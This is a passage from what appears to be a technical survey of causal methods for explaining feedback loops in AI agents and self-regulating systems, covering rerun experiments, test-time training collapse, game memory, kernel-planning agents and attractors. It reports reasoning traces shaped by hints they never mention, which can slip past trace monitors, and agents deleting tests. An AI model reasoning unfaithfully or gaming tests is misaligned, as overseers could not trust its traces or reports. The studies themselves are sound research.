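| First action that makes the goal impossible to reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | None, if the agent could still restore the test |

The disagreement comes from the definitions, so unlimited reruns wouldn't resolve it. The earliest error is the natural choice for a developer who wants to prevent the first mistake, for example by rewriting the documentation that the agent misread. But almost any early step can qualify if we allow a generous enough correction. For example, a warning about two-digit years at step 1 would also have prevented the deletion. The definition works only if it requires the step to contain a mistake by some standard that doesn't depend on how the run ended.

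The last step at which a new decision would help is a better guide to where a safeguard belongs. A rule that requires human approval before an agent deletes a test would have stopped this failure and others that began with a different misreading.

Many runs have no single decisive step. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion otherwise. Two thirds of the judges' labels belonged to runs that eroded. In their tests on 62 runs, Canale and Soulis found 5 that no model could rescue by changing one action, which they take as a sign that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

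The measured chance of success was more useful than a judge's label for deciding when to restart an agent. Shen and colleagues compared the chance of success from continuing with the chance from starting again with the remaining steps. They estimated that restarting as soon as a fresh start was clearly better would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge had named lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. Measuring these chances takes hundreds of continuations, so it would rarely be worthwhile for an ordinary run, but the measurements can be used to test methods that need less computation to predict when a run is lost.

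## Testing one link of the loop at a time

When an investigator reruns an agent from a chosen step, everything after that step can change at once, so the rerun can't separate effects that pass through the prompt from effects that pass through the files. To separate them, the investigator can cut one of these connections and leave the rest of the loop running.

### What it means to cut a connection

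After an ordinary intervention, everything that depends on the variable receives the new value. Cutting a connection replaces the variable in one equation only. In the loop of retries and errors, we could show the agent a false error count, s, while the real errors stay in the program:

- x = 0.8s + u
- y = −0.8x + v

Suppose a harder task raises v by 1. In the intact loop, s equals y, so the agent retries more and errors rise by only 0.61. If we hold s at its usual level of 0, the agent doesn't respond and errors rise by 1, so the feedback removes 0.39 of an error. Comparing easy and hard tasks in the intact loop would show only the 0.61 rise.

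The substitute value can be a constant, as here. It can also come from a recording of another run, or from a second copy of the system that never receives the first copy's output.

### A model that learns from its own output

Most language models keep the same weights while people use them. In test-time training, part of the network keeps learning from the text it processes, so it can retain information from the beginning of a long document after that part has left its attention window. If the model also writes that text, this creates a feedback loop in which the weights determine the text that then changes them. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) tested the links of this loop separately in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*.

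Most of the experiments used a small model labelled 125M, for its approximate number of parameters. It reads about 8,000 tokens of a real book and then writes 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens each. After every chunk, it takes one training step on what it has just written, which changes weights in the last three of its 12 layers. The researchers occasionally pause the run to measure how well the model predicts later passages of the same book. They then restore the model's state from before the measurement, so the measurement can't influence what follows. In the comparison run, the model writes and reads its own text in the same way but discards each update.

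Keeping the updates raised the loss on real text by 3.01 nats, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 4.20. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, measured in nats, so a rise of 3.01 means that this probability fell by a factor of about 20. The rise was 6.00 nats in a 760M model and 0.40 in a 3B model. It took time to develop, and after 16,000 tokens the runs that kept the updates were still close to those that didn't. The same kind of update slightly improved predictions when the model learned from real books, so learning wasn't harmful in itself.

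The figure of 3.01 combines effects from several causal routes. An update changes the model's predictions directly, but it also changes the text the model writes next, which the model then reads and learns from.

Luo and colleagues first cut the connection from the weights to the text by having a frozen copy of the original model write all the chunks while a separate copy learned from them. The learner still trained after every chunk but could no longer influence later ones. Its excess loss was 0.05 nats, so the cut removed 98.3% of the damage (98.8% in the 760M model). Training on machine-written text is therefore not enough to cause the damage. Large weight changes aren't enough either, because in a second set of runs the learner with the frozen writer moved further from its original weights than the model in the loop did.

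However, freezing the writer also keeps the text from degrading, whereas the text in the live loop had become almost entirely repetitive by the end. To measure this text's effect, the researchers saved it and gave it to a model that had adapted to a different book. When this model only read the saved text, its loss on real passages was 1.606 nats above the comparison, because the repetitive text was still in its attention window. When it also learned from the text, its loss was 3.874 nats above the comparison. Learning from the text therefore added 2.268 nats.

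| Writer of the text | Does the model keep its updates? | Excess loss on real text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The learning model | Yes | 3.01 |
| The same model without lasting updates | No (the comparison run) | 0 |
| A frozen copy | Yes | 0.05 |
| Saved text from a degraded run | No | 1.61 |
| Saved text from a degraded run | Yes | 3.87 |

Luo and colleagues write that their comparisons locate the path to the damage and don't assign additive shares of one loss. By their account, the results don't mean that feedback causes 98.3% of the damage, or that reading causes 1.606 nats of it and learning causes the rest.

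The damage needs both halves of the loop, so cutting either half removes nearly all of it. Discarding the updates removes 100% by definition and freezing the writer removes 98.3%, which add up to 198.3%. The replay figures also come from a different set of eight books. They add up to 3.874 nats, more than the 3.01 in the main experiment or the 2.83 that the live loop produced with those eight books. The damage from learning also depends on the text. With the same eight books, learning from the saved text added 2.268 nats, but learning from a frozen writer's text added only 0.07.

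The replay also clarifies the result with the frozen writer. The model that received the saved text had no influence on it, yet was damaged at least as much as a model in the live loop. This suggests that the loop causes harm mainly by producing bad text, and that a model can be damaged without learning from its own output.

Smaller experiments showed how the damage builds up. The researchers copied a model just before it processed a chunk, then let one copy keep the update and made the other discard it. Keeping the update improved prediction of the chunk itself but increased the loss on the next real passage. In the live loop, this increase grew from 0.006 nats early in the run to 0.113 late in the run. With a frozen writer, it stayed below 0.005. The effect varied widely between passages. When other models replayed late passages from these runs, the mean increase after learning from a passage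 was 0.75 nats, but the median was 0.006. All 12 of the large increases came from four of the 24 saved texts.

Cutting the loop only occasionally can also work. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 chunks with real text. Spacing the real chunks evenly left 6% of the damage, while grouping them into bursts left 60%, because the model could then write 12 chunks in a row instead of three.

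One proposed remedy is to keep an update only if it doesn't worsen the model's prediction of a separate real passage. This removed nearly all the damage, but the 125M model kept only 22 of 936 updates, so it almost stopped learning from its own text.

The same cut helped an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fully succeeded in 16.0% of tasks without any learning, 10.5% when it learned from its own actions, and 18.0% when it learned from a frozen copy's actions.

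### Hints that a trace never mentions

A hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer directly or by changing the reasoning the model writes first. Removing the hint and rerunning the model removes both effects. Macar and colleagues found a way to keep only the effect that passes through the reasoning.

They gave a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. Then they did the following:

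1. Cut the trace after a sentence.
2. Put the part before the cut into a prompt with the same question and no hint.
3. Let the model finish the trace 100 times and record the answers.
4. Repeat this for every sentence.

After the researchers removed the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often the more of the trace they kept. The hint therefore didn't work only directly. If it had, the model should have returned to its usual answers as soon as the hint was gone. The rate usually climbed gradually, without a jump at any one sentence, and the model without the hint didn't immediately backtrack.

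Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. A model makes many small decisions while it reasons, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step, and the hint slightly biases a lot of them. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

A trace can therefore be influenced by something that never appears in it. Searching the text for the professor would find nothing. Resampling one sentence at a time might find only a series of small effects, each easy to dismiss. A monitoring program that looks for a single lie could also fail, since every sentence might be defensible on its own. Deleting the hint from the prompt after the model has begun to reason does not remove the hint's influence.

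Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. This is an important weakness, because the rate was bound to be high by the last sentence, whatever had produced the trace. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might show a similar climb, and transplanting some of them too would show how much of the curve is due to the hint. The result for "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it covers all the traces. The researchers chose the 40 questions because the hint had worked on them, so those questions are also weak evidence of how often hints succeed.

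The reverse transplant would measure the direct route. An investigator would put a trace written without the hint into the prompt with the hint and see whether the answers still shift. The direct route could have the larger effect in a model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down. In the experiments by Zaman and Srivastava described earlier, the route through the text sometimes worked against the hint.

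In their experiment with job applications, Macar and colleagues also studied an unmentioned cause, the candidate's name. Qwen3-8B made different remarks about the same CV depending on whether the name suggested a Black woman or a White man. In a regression, these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs. This evidence is weaker than a transplant because the regression only correlates remarks with decisions. The researchers set the names themselves, so the name's effect on the remarks is causal, but a model that is already leaning towards rejection may make different remarks for that reason.

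### Repairing what an agent inherits

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to edit an agent's history without changing the restored files. An investigator can repair errors in the history, attribute the same words to a different speaker, replace a passage with neutral or idealised text of equal length, or insert an error.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, did the opposite and repaired the files. They collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, most of them three bugs long, in which later bugs involve the same code as earlier ones. Seven models worked on each chain under three conditions:

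| Code at the start of each bug | Conversation at the start of each bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bugs correctly fixed | New | 58.9% |
| The agent's own earlier changes | New | 36.5% |
| The agent's own earlier changes | Continued from the earlier bugs | 36.9% |

Clean code made a difference of 22 percentage points. Keeping the old conversation made almost no difference, except for GPT-5.5, which gained about 5 points.

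The first bug in each chain is a useful control because the agent hasn't inherited anything yet. In the version of the agent that summarises long conversations, the models fixed 58% of first bugs in the clean condition and 60% in sequence. For third bugs, the figures were 68% and 21%, so the drop in sequence didn't happen because later bugs were harder in themselves.

The agents' mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests require details that no earlier bug report mentioned. The official fixes contain those details, but an agent could do everything the reports asked and still miss them. Jin and colleagues also attribute 48% of the failures on later bugs to the chain, because the same agent fixed those bugs when it started from clean code. This share is probably too high, because agents' results vary between runs and some bugs fixed on one attempt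 would go unfixed on a second attempt under identical conditions.

### Eighty rounds of memory

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, edited the history itself. Two copies of a model play a game for up to 500 rounds, and each is given a record of the most recent rounds. In one game, both players receive 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a player who exploits a cooperating partner receives 20. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 51% of the time when given the last two rounds, and only 6.9% when given the last 80.

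A longer history contains more betrayals, but it also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated, leaving the last two real. Cooperation rose to 97.4%, so prompt length can't have caused the collapse.

Replacing the history does two things, however. It removes the real betrayals, and it adds 78 examples of cooperation that a model might simply imitate. Liu and colleagues' results for a history of only two rounds help to tell these apart:

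| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real rounds after 78 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |

In every model, the invented history produced more cooperation than hiding the old rounds did. For Llama-3.3-70B, hiding the old rounds accounts for only roughly half of the rise to 97.4%, and the invented cooperation apparently accounts for the rest.

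In another game, the researchers filled the same 78 places with a mixture of cooperative and uncooperative rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3% after the mixed one. This comparison is cleaner because both histories are invented and equally long.

Another of the paper's results shows how comparing whole runs can mislead. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing before each move and 100% of the time when it gave only its move. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning makes the problem worse. But if both players always cooperate, neither has any betrayals to remember, so the two versions of the model were reacting to very different histories. To test the reasoning alone, we would give both versions the same recorded history full of betrayals and compare their next moves.

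### The same words from a different speaker

Chat programs label every piece of text as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how a model treats a mistake. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's own thoughts and kept the tasks in which the model failed to correct it. Then they asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions they also added a copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory.

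Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the wrong claim in arithmetic problems when given only the request. When a copy also appeared as a stored memory, it did so 87% of the time. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase in rejections.

Adding a labeled copy of the claim also draws the model's attention to the mistake, so the label might not be what raises the rejection rate. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim among the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 7 points, which could be chance with 30 tasks. Putting the copy in a wrapper without a speaker's label raised it by up to 23 points, and labeling the copy as memory raised it by 53. A visible boundary therefore helps, but the label adds another 30 points.

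These results concern whether models openly point out an error. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and changing the label didn't significantly improve their final answers. The effect also seems smaller in models trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1 always rejected the claim in every condition, so changing the label couldn't improve its result.

Chen and colleagues also planted errors in problems that the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the lower rate to 70%.

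That last result may help explain why false test results misled much stronger models in the COBALT experiments described earlier, since an agent asked to make the tests pass has more or less been told to trust them.

### Freezing the program between revisions

In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and improve them over many generations. Before each revision, a planner reads reports from a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures speed.

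If we switch off the profiler for a whole run, the first revision comes out differently, so the next reports describe a different program. After seven generations, the run may have little in common with the original. The final speeds would then reflect both the profiler's effect on every decision and all the differences that followed from the early ones.

Chong and colleagues built CUDAnalyst, a tool that freezes the program at each generation. It changes only the reports given to the planner, lets the agent make one revision, and checks whether the new program compiles, gives correct results and runs faster than a baseline. Because the revisions being compared all start from the same program, differences between earlier generations can't affect the comparison.

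Planning with reports improved the results, especially for weaker models, but planning without reports made them worse. A plan also adds text to the prompt, which might help by itself, so a control replaced the plans with an empty template of the same length. This mainly hurt the weaker models, so the content of the plans had helped them. The stronger models did about as well with the template, which suggests that they made little use of the plans. Shuffling the reports between programs, which kept the amount of feedback the same, hurt every model.

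To compare the three reports, Chong and colleagues measured the success rate with every combination of them. A report's Banzhaf value is the equally weighted average of how much it adds to the success rate over the four combinations of the other two. The Shapley value averages the same four differences, but gives a weight of one third each to the cases where neither or both of the other reports are present, and one sixth each to the two cases where only one is. Chong and colleagues chose the Banzhaf value because the planner reads all the reports at once, so they have no natural order. The reports can also vary independently, which avoids the impossible combinations that arise when we apply this kind of averaging to the steps of a run.

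They also measured how much two reports, i and j, depend on each other:

interaction = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(neither)

In a made-up example, 40% of revisions succeed with no reports, 42% with the debugger's report, 50% with the profiler's and 62% with both. The interaction is 62 − 42 − 50 + 40 = 10 percentage points. In the experiments, interactions grew in later generations, and the debugger's report added little by itself but helped in combination with the others.

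Freezing limits all these results to a single revision. A report that improves the next version might still lead the agent towards a design that can't become much faster. Only complete runs could show that, and many would be needed because runs diverge from one another.

### Combinations that the intact loop never produces

The main objection to cutting a connection is that it can put a system in a state it would never reach by itself. In the live loop of Luo and colleagues, a model's text always reflects its current weights, but a frozen writer's text doesn't. An agent that sees 78 rounds of perfect cooperation followed by two betrayals is also in an unusual state. So is the agent that deleted the test, if we correct its history but leave code that contradicts it in the files.

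The model may react to the contradiction itself, for example by rereading files it would otherwise have trusted. Even if it doesn't, the effect we measure may be real but irrelevant to ordinary runs.

Matched controls deal with much of the first problem. Suppose any splice changes the outcome by m, whatever text we insert, and the content we care about changes it by c. A spliced run with that content then differs from an ordinary run by c + m, but from a spliced run without it by only c. This is why Luo and colleagues had the same model process the same saved text with and without learning, and why Chen and colleagues repeated the wrong claim under the model's own label. The empty plan and the mixed game history work the same way.

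The subtraction fails if the splice also changes the size of c. A model that detects a contradiction may give less weight to everything in its history, and both spliced runs would then understate the effect. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore handwritten sentences, so this is a realistic worry. For a transplanted trace, an investigator can at least compute how probable the text is under the new prompt. If the model would almost never have written it there, the result is less trustworthy.

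Making the cut in stages also helps. Liu and colleagues varied the number of real rounds from 2 to 80. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation fell from 88% with 2 real rounds to 71% with 10, 46% with 20 and 12% with 40. A steady decline like this is easier to believe than one extreme comparison, because the milder edits are closer to histories the players could have produced.

For the deleted test, we could change the history and the files both separately and together. Suppose the agent deletes the test at these rates (again invented):

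| | Files as recorded | Files without the mistaken edits |
|---|---|---|
| History as recorded | 60% | 30% |
| History corrected | 45% | 5% |

The top left and bottom right cells are consistent situations, and the other two are unnatural. The difference between the consistent cells, 55 percentage points, is the effect of the misreading through both routes. Correcting only the history removes 15 points, correcting only the files removes 30, and the other 10 disappear only when we correct both. Correcting the history removes 15 points when the files contain the mistaken edits and 25 when they don't. If we report all four rates, we don't have to choose one of these numbers as the effect of the history.

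Some mismatches, however, occur in ordinary use. Colleagues change files while an agent is working, and agent programs replace long histories with summaries. Developers often open a new conversation to continue with code that an agent wrote in an old one. ChainSWE tested this case by keeping the agent's changes and discarding the conversation. In such cases, developers need to know the effect with the connection cut.

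## Explaining loops that settle, recover or have several end states

Many loops eventually stop changing or begin to repeat. An investigator who looks only after this happens may find no trace of the starting text, an inserted sentence or even a permanent change of settings. In dynamical systems theory, an **attractor** is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a loop tends to return after small disturbances. Its **basin** is the set of starting points from which the loop reaches it.

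### Paraphrases and bug fixes that repeat

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds, with each paraphrase becoming the input for the next round. The wording tended to alternate between two groups of similar texts rather than drift ever further from the original. For example, a sentence about the US Senate began with "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" in round 9.

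The task itself probably encourages a cycle of two. A model that has to reword text A can't return A, so it writes its preferred alternative, B. If A is also its preferred alternative to B, the loop alternates between them. As the rounds went on, each text did become easier to predict from the one after it. The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models.

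The main score measures how similar each paraphrase is to the one two rounds earlier, and equals 1 if the two are always identical. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are not the share of runs that end in a cycle, and a text that stopped changing would also score 1. The evidence for alternation comes from comparing every pair of rounds, which showed that texts from even rounds resembled one another more than they resembled texts from odd rounds.

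Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, ran a similar loop with code. They took 20 programming problems with 40 C++ solutions each, some correct and some not. A model looked for bugs in a solution and fixed them, then did the same again, given only the resulting program. At temperature 0, each program depends only on the previous one, so once a program repeats, the loop has reached a fixed point or a cycle.

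The models were better at breaking programs than at repairing them. In runs that started from correct programs, they made these changes per round at temperature 0:

| Model and type of edit | Correct programs broken | Incorrect programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit at a time | 29.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit at a time | 42.4% | 4.1% |
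| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.6% |

The one exception was Gemini rewriting whole files in runs that started from incorrect programs. It repaired 10.1% and broke 7.3%.

Cycles were more common and longer when the model could make only one edit per round. In one case, Gemini changed l − k + 1 to l − k and then changed it back, each time explaining why the existing version was wrong. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the final program worked depended on when the loop stopped.

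A fixed point can mean that the model found no more bugs, replaced a passage with an identical one, or tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file. Both models are small and saw neither test results nor earlier versions of the program. An agent that could see its history might notice that it was undoing its own edits.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured how often a longer loop returns to earlier outputs. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite make 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid change. Of 150 runs, 71% visited fewer than 100 different programs. If we ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right, 87% of the runs visited fewer than 20 different program structures. A conventional method that makes random changes visited about 270 programs and 143 structures per run,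 so the model wasn't running out of possible programs.

### What sets an end state and what selects it

The rates in the table show how a loop's starting point can stop affecting its result. Suppose a model breaks 29.3% of correct programs and repairs 6.2% of incorrect ones in every round. The share of correct programs will eventually settle at 6.2/(6.2 + 29.3), or 17%, whether all or none were correct at first. After ten rounds, the difference between these two cases will have shrunk to about 1% of its original size.

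The starting programs therefore have zero total effect on the eventual share, although they strongly affect the first few rounds. The two rates cause the 17% share. To explain those rates, an investigator has to compare models, prompts or types of edit.

The real loops depended more on their starting points than this. In runs that started from incorrect programs, Gemini's rates for single edits were 26.1% and 2.3%, which would give a long-run share of 8%. Programs differ in more ways than whether they pass the tests, and at temperature 0 each starting program leads to one particular attractor.

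Explaining a settled loop requires finding out why its attractors are where they are and what determines which one a run reaches. To explain where the attractors are, the investigator changes something that acts in every round. When Gurkan and colleagues gave the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", 30 runs visited an average of 1.7 structures each. With "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", the average was 140. The model also mattered. In some runs Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 different programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, though there was only one run for each combination of model and prompt.

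The size of the starting program had only a modest effect on these counts. But two runs could each visit ten structures and share none, so similar counts don't show that runs from different starting programs end in the same place.

Wang-Lin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's internal states on programs it confidently judged buggy with its states on programs it judged bug-free. The average difference gave them a direction in the network. When they shifted the model's internal state against this direction during the loop, the model stopped editing. Every correct program stayed correct, but no incorrect program was repaired. This is good evidence that the model's tendency to judge code as buggy drives the loop, whatever the starting program.

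To learn what determines which of several attractors a run reaches, the investigator should instead keep the model, prompt and type of edit the same, start from many different texts and record where each run ends. Above temperature 0, random draws also affect where a run ends, so each starting text needs several runs. If runs end in cycles, the investigator should compare the whole cycles and not just the last texts. Two runs can alternate between the same two paraphrases but be out of step, in which case their texts after round 15 would differ only because of timing.

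### A lasting change with a temporary effect

Some loops return to their old values even after a permanent change. **Perfect adaptation** means that a variable responds temporarily to a lasting change and then goes back to exactly where it was. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, explain it with a bathtub that fills from a tap while water runs out through the drain. Let I be the inflow, D the water level, P the pressure at the drain, O the outflow and K the size of the drain. With the numbers from their simulation, the rates of change are:

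- rate of D = 1.1 × (I − O)
- rate of P = 1.2D − P
- rate of O = 0.8KP − O

The inflow is always 5. At rest all three rates are zero, so the outflow must also be 5. The last equation then gives the pressure and the middle one gives the level. Suppose that someone narrows the drain from 1.2 to 0.8:

| | At rest, drain 1.2 | At rest, drain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure | 5.21 | 7.81 |
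| Level | 4.34 | 6.51 |

The outflow falls at first, so water accumulates. Deeper water presses harder on the drain, and the level keeps rising until the outflow is 5 again.

A randomised experiment wouldn't reveal the effect if the experimenters measured only the outflow, and only after the tubs had settled. They would have to measure the outflow earlier, or measure the water level.

The same thing can happen with AI systems that work through a queue. Suppose that 100 support tickets arrive every day and an agent closes half of its backlog each day. The backlog stays at 200 tickets, and the agent closes 100 a day. After an update, it closes only a quarter of the backlog each day. It closes 50 tickets on the first day, about 63 on the second and 72 on the third. The backlog keeps growing until it levels off at 400 tickets, when the agent is again closing 100 a day. A monthly report of closed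 tickets would show no lasting change, even though the update doubled the waiting time.

The loop of retries and errors also resisted disturbances, but it removed only 39% of an added error. The tub behaves differently because, in its equation, the water level keeps changing whenever inflow and outflow are unequal, so the tub can settle only when they are equal. This holds for any positive values of the constants. In the earlier example of an early error and a check, the total effect was zero only because the two paths happened to have effects of equal size.

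Programs that infer causes from data often assume that independent variables have no causal connection, an assumption called faithfulness. Kennaway's controller violates it. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) argues that other self-regulating systems do too, and that we should expect such cases to be widespread.

### Arrows that reverse at rest

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon published a method in 1953 for finding the causal order in a set of equations. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, extended it and proved which interventions the result can predict. For the bathtub at rest, **causal ordering** works like this:

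1. The tap alone determines the inflow.
2. The equation I − O = 0 then determines the outflow.
3. Given the outflow and the size of the drain, 0.8KP − O = 0 determines the pressure.
4. Given the pressure, 1.2D − P = 0 determines the level.

(If some equations can only be solved together, their variables form a group that shares one place in the order.)

When the water level is steady, the inflow therefore determines the outflow, the outflow and the drain determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the level. While the level is still changing, it affects the pressure, the pressure affects the outflow, and the outflow affects the level. The order reverses because the equation for how fast the level changes determines the outflow once the level is steady.

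Blom and Mooij use this difference to recognise perfect adaptation without running a simulation. The drain has a path to the outflow in the moving system but not in the resting order, so it should affect the outflow only temporarily. The test requires that the system settles, and it can miss some cases unless someone first rewrites the equations.

The reversal can mislead a program that infers causal graphs from data collected after the loop has settled. In the ticket example, the agent closes more tickets because more are waiting, but such a program could draw an arrow from closed tickets to the backlog, as if closing tickets made the queue longer.

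Blom and Mooij simulated a chain of proteins in which RAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK weakens the signal at the start of the chain. In 500 simulated cells, they varied how strongly MEK acts on ERK. The discovery method they used concludes that X causes Y if an outside change is associated with both variables but becomes independent of Y once X is known. It concluded that MEK causes RAF, although RAF activates MEK in the simulation.

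The reversed arrow from MEK to RAF is partly right. Weakening MEK's action on ERK reduces the feedback, which raises RAF, so intervening on MEK's activity does affect RAF through the loop. But the arrow doesn't represent the direct mechanism, and it doesn't show that RAF has no effect on MEK. In real cells, an inhibitor of MEK's activity did raise RAF, but the data lacked the full statistical pattern behind the reversed arrow, so they don't confirm that perfect adaptation explains reversed arrows in biology.

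### Holding a variable or nudging it once

If someone empties a bucket of water into the tub, the level and the outflow rise and then return to their old values. If someone instead adds water as needed to hold the level at 6, the pressure settles at 7.2 and the outflow at 6.9, and both stay there for as long as the person keeps doing this.

Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, argues that some systems require two incompatible causal models, one for while someone holds a variable fixed and one for after they let go. Weinberger therefore rejects the common view that a causal model is inadequate if it makes systematically false predictions about interventions on its own variables. The model of the freely settling tub is still useful, even though it can't predict what happens when someone holds the level fixed.

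*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) points out that feedback doesn't hold a variable fixed in this sense either. The outflow returns to 5, but it must first move away from 5 for the water level to adjust.

Intervening and then letting the system settle can give a different answer from working out the model at rest and then intervening in that model. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, objected to causal reasoning with equilibrium models for this reason. In the bathtub, holding the level at 6 and then letting the rest settle gives an outflow of 6.9, which is correct. In the resting order, the level comes last and affects nothing, so the model at rest wrongly predicts that the outflow stays at 5.

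Sometimes the system never reaches a new state of rest. If a pump holds the outflow at 4 while the inflow is 5, the level rises forever. Dash and Druzdzel (2001) proved that in a class of equilibrium models, manipulating certain variables always causes this kind of instability.

*Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (Dash, 2005) also applied a discovery program to simulated bathtubs at rest and read the resulting graph as causal. Blom and Mooij reply that the graph alone doesn't specify what "intervening on the level" means. If rain adds 1 unit of water to the tub, the outflow rises to 6, and the pressure and level rise too. If the tub is moved to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, only the level is different once the tub settles. Both could count as interventions on the level, but the rain changes the equation for how fast the level rises, while gravity changes the equation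 for pressure.

Their solution is to keep the equations in the graph and name the equation that an intervention changes. This removes the ambiguity, but as Dash warned, the arrows between the variables at rest still don't show the result of holding the level fixed.

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, similarly distinguish changing a system's state from changing its parameters. In their simulated tumour, removing 60% of the volume on day 10 only sets growth back by ten days, after which the tumour follows the same path as before. Lowering the maximum size it can reach produces a path that was impossible under the old parameters. They propose counting an intervention as a change to the dynamics only if the original system couldn't have followed the new path from any other starting point.

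This test is useful but doesn't separate temporary effects from lasting ones. The size of the drain is a parameter, yet changing it affects the outflow only temporarily. A single change of state can have a permanent effect if it moves the system into another basin, as Steele and colleagues recognise.

| Intervention | Loop with one attractor | Loop with several attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge a variable once | The loop returns | The loop returns or moves to another attractor |
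| Hold a variable fixed | The rest settles around it or never settles | The same, and after release the loop may end somewhere new |
| Change a parameter | The attractor usually moves, but some variables may return to their old values | Attractors may move, appear or disappear |

A sentence in the system prompt acts in every round, like a parameter. A message inserted once is like a nudge if the agent program soon drops it from the prompt. If the program keeps the whole conversation, the message stays in every later prompt, so inserting it is closer to holding something fixed.

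### How much text it takes to redirect a loop

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to redirect a loop. GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, and at a chosen step Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens that looked like a natural continuation. A program then grouped the texts by the similarity of their last 4,000 characters.

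Two undisturbed runs with the same prompt ended in different groups 35% of the time because of random sampling. Inserting about 40 tokens into one of the runs raised that rate to 50%, so the insertion accounts for only about 15 percentage points. With larger insertions, the rate levelled off near 67%, at most about 32 points above the rate for undisturbed runs.

A different final text also doesn't show that the insertion pushed the loop somewhere and kept it there. For that, Kaplanski counted runs that left their group at the insertion and were still outside it at the end:

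| Memory | Inserted tokens | Runs that left and stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% |
| Full history | 400 | about 50% |
| Full history | 1,500 | 75–80% |

Comparing 36% with 75–80% would exaggerate the importance of memory, because the higher figure also comes from a much larger insertion. When both insertions are 400 tokens, full history adds about 14 percentage points. These figures should be compared with how often undisturbed runs change groups at the same step and do not return. The 35% noise floor measures something else, so it should not be subtracted from them.

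Fewer runs stayed in the group they jumped to than stayed away from the old one. With limited memory, only about 16% stayed in the new group. With full history, 51% did after 1,500 tokens and 32% after 2,000. Most of this drop with more text came from stopping the measurement early. When Kaplanski let the loops run for another 50 steps, the figures were 53% and 46%.

With limited memory, the inserted text drops out of the prompt after 10 to 15 steps. A loop that then returns to its old group may have a strong attractor there, or it may have lost the text that was pushing it away. With full history, the text stays in the prompt, so a lasting change may only mean that the text is still affecting the loop. Deleting the insertion from the full history after ten steps would help to separate these explanations. If the loop stayed in its new group, it would probably have more than one attractor,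 but if it returned, the inserted text was holding it away.

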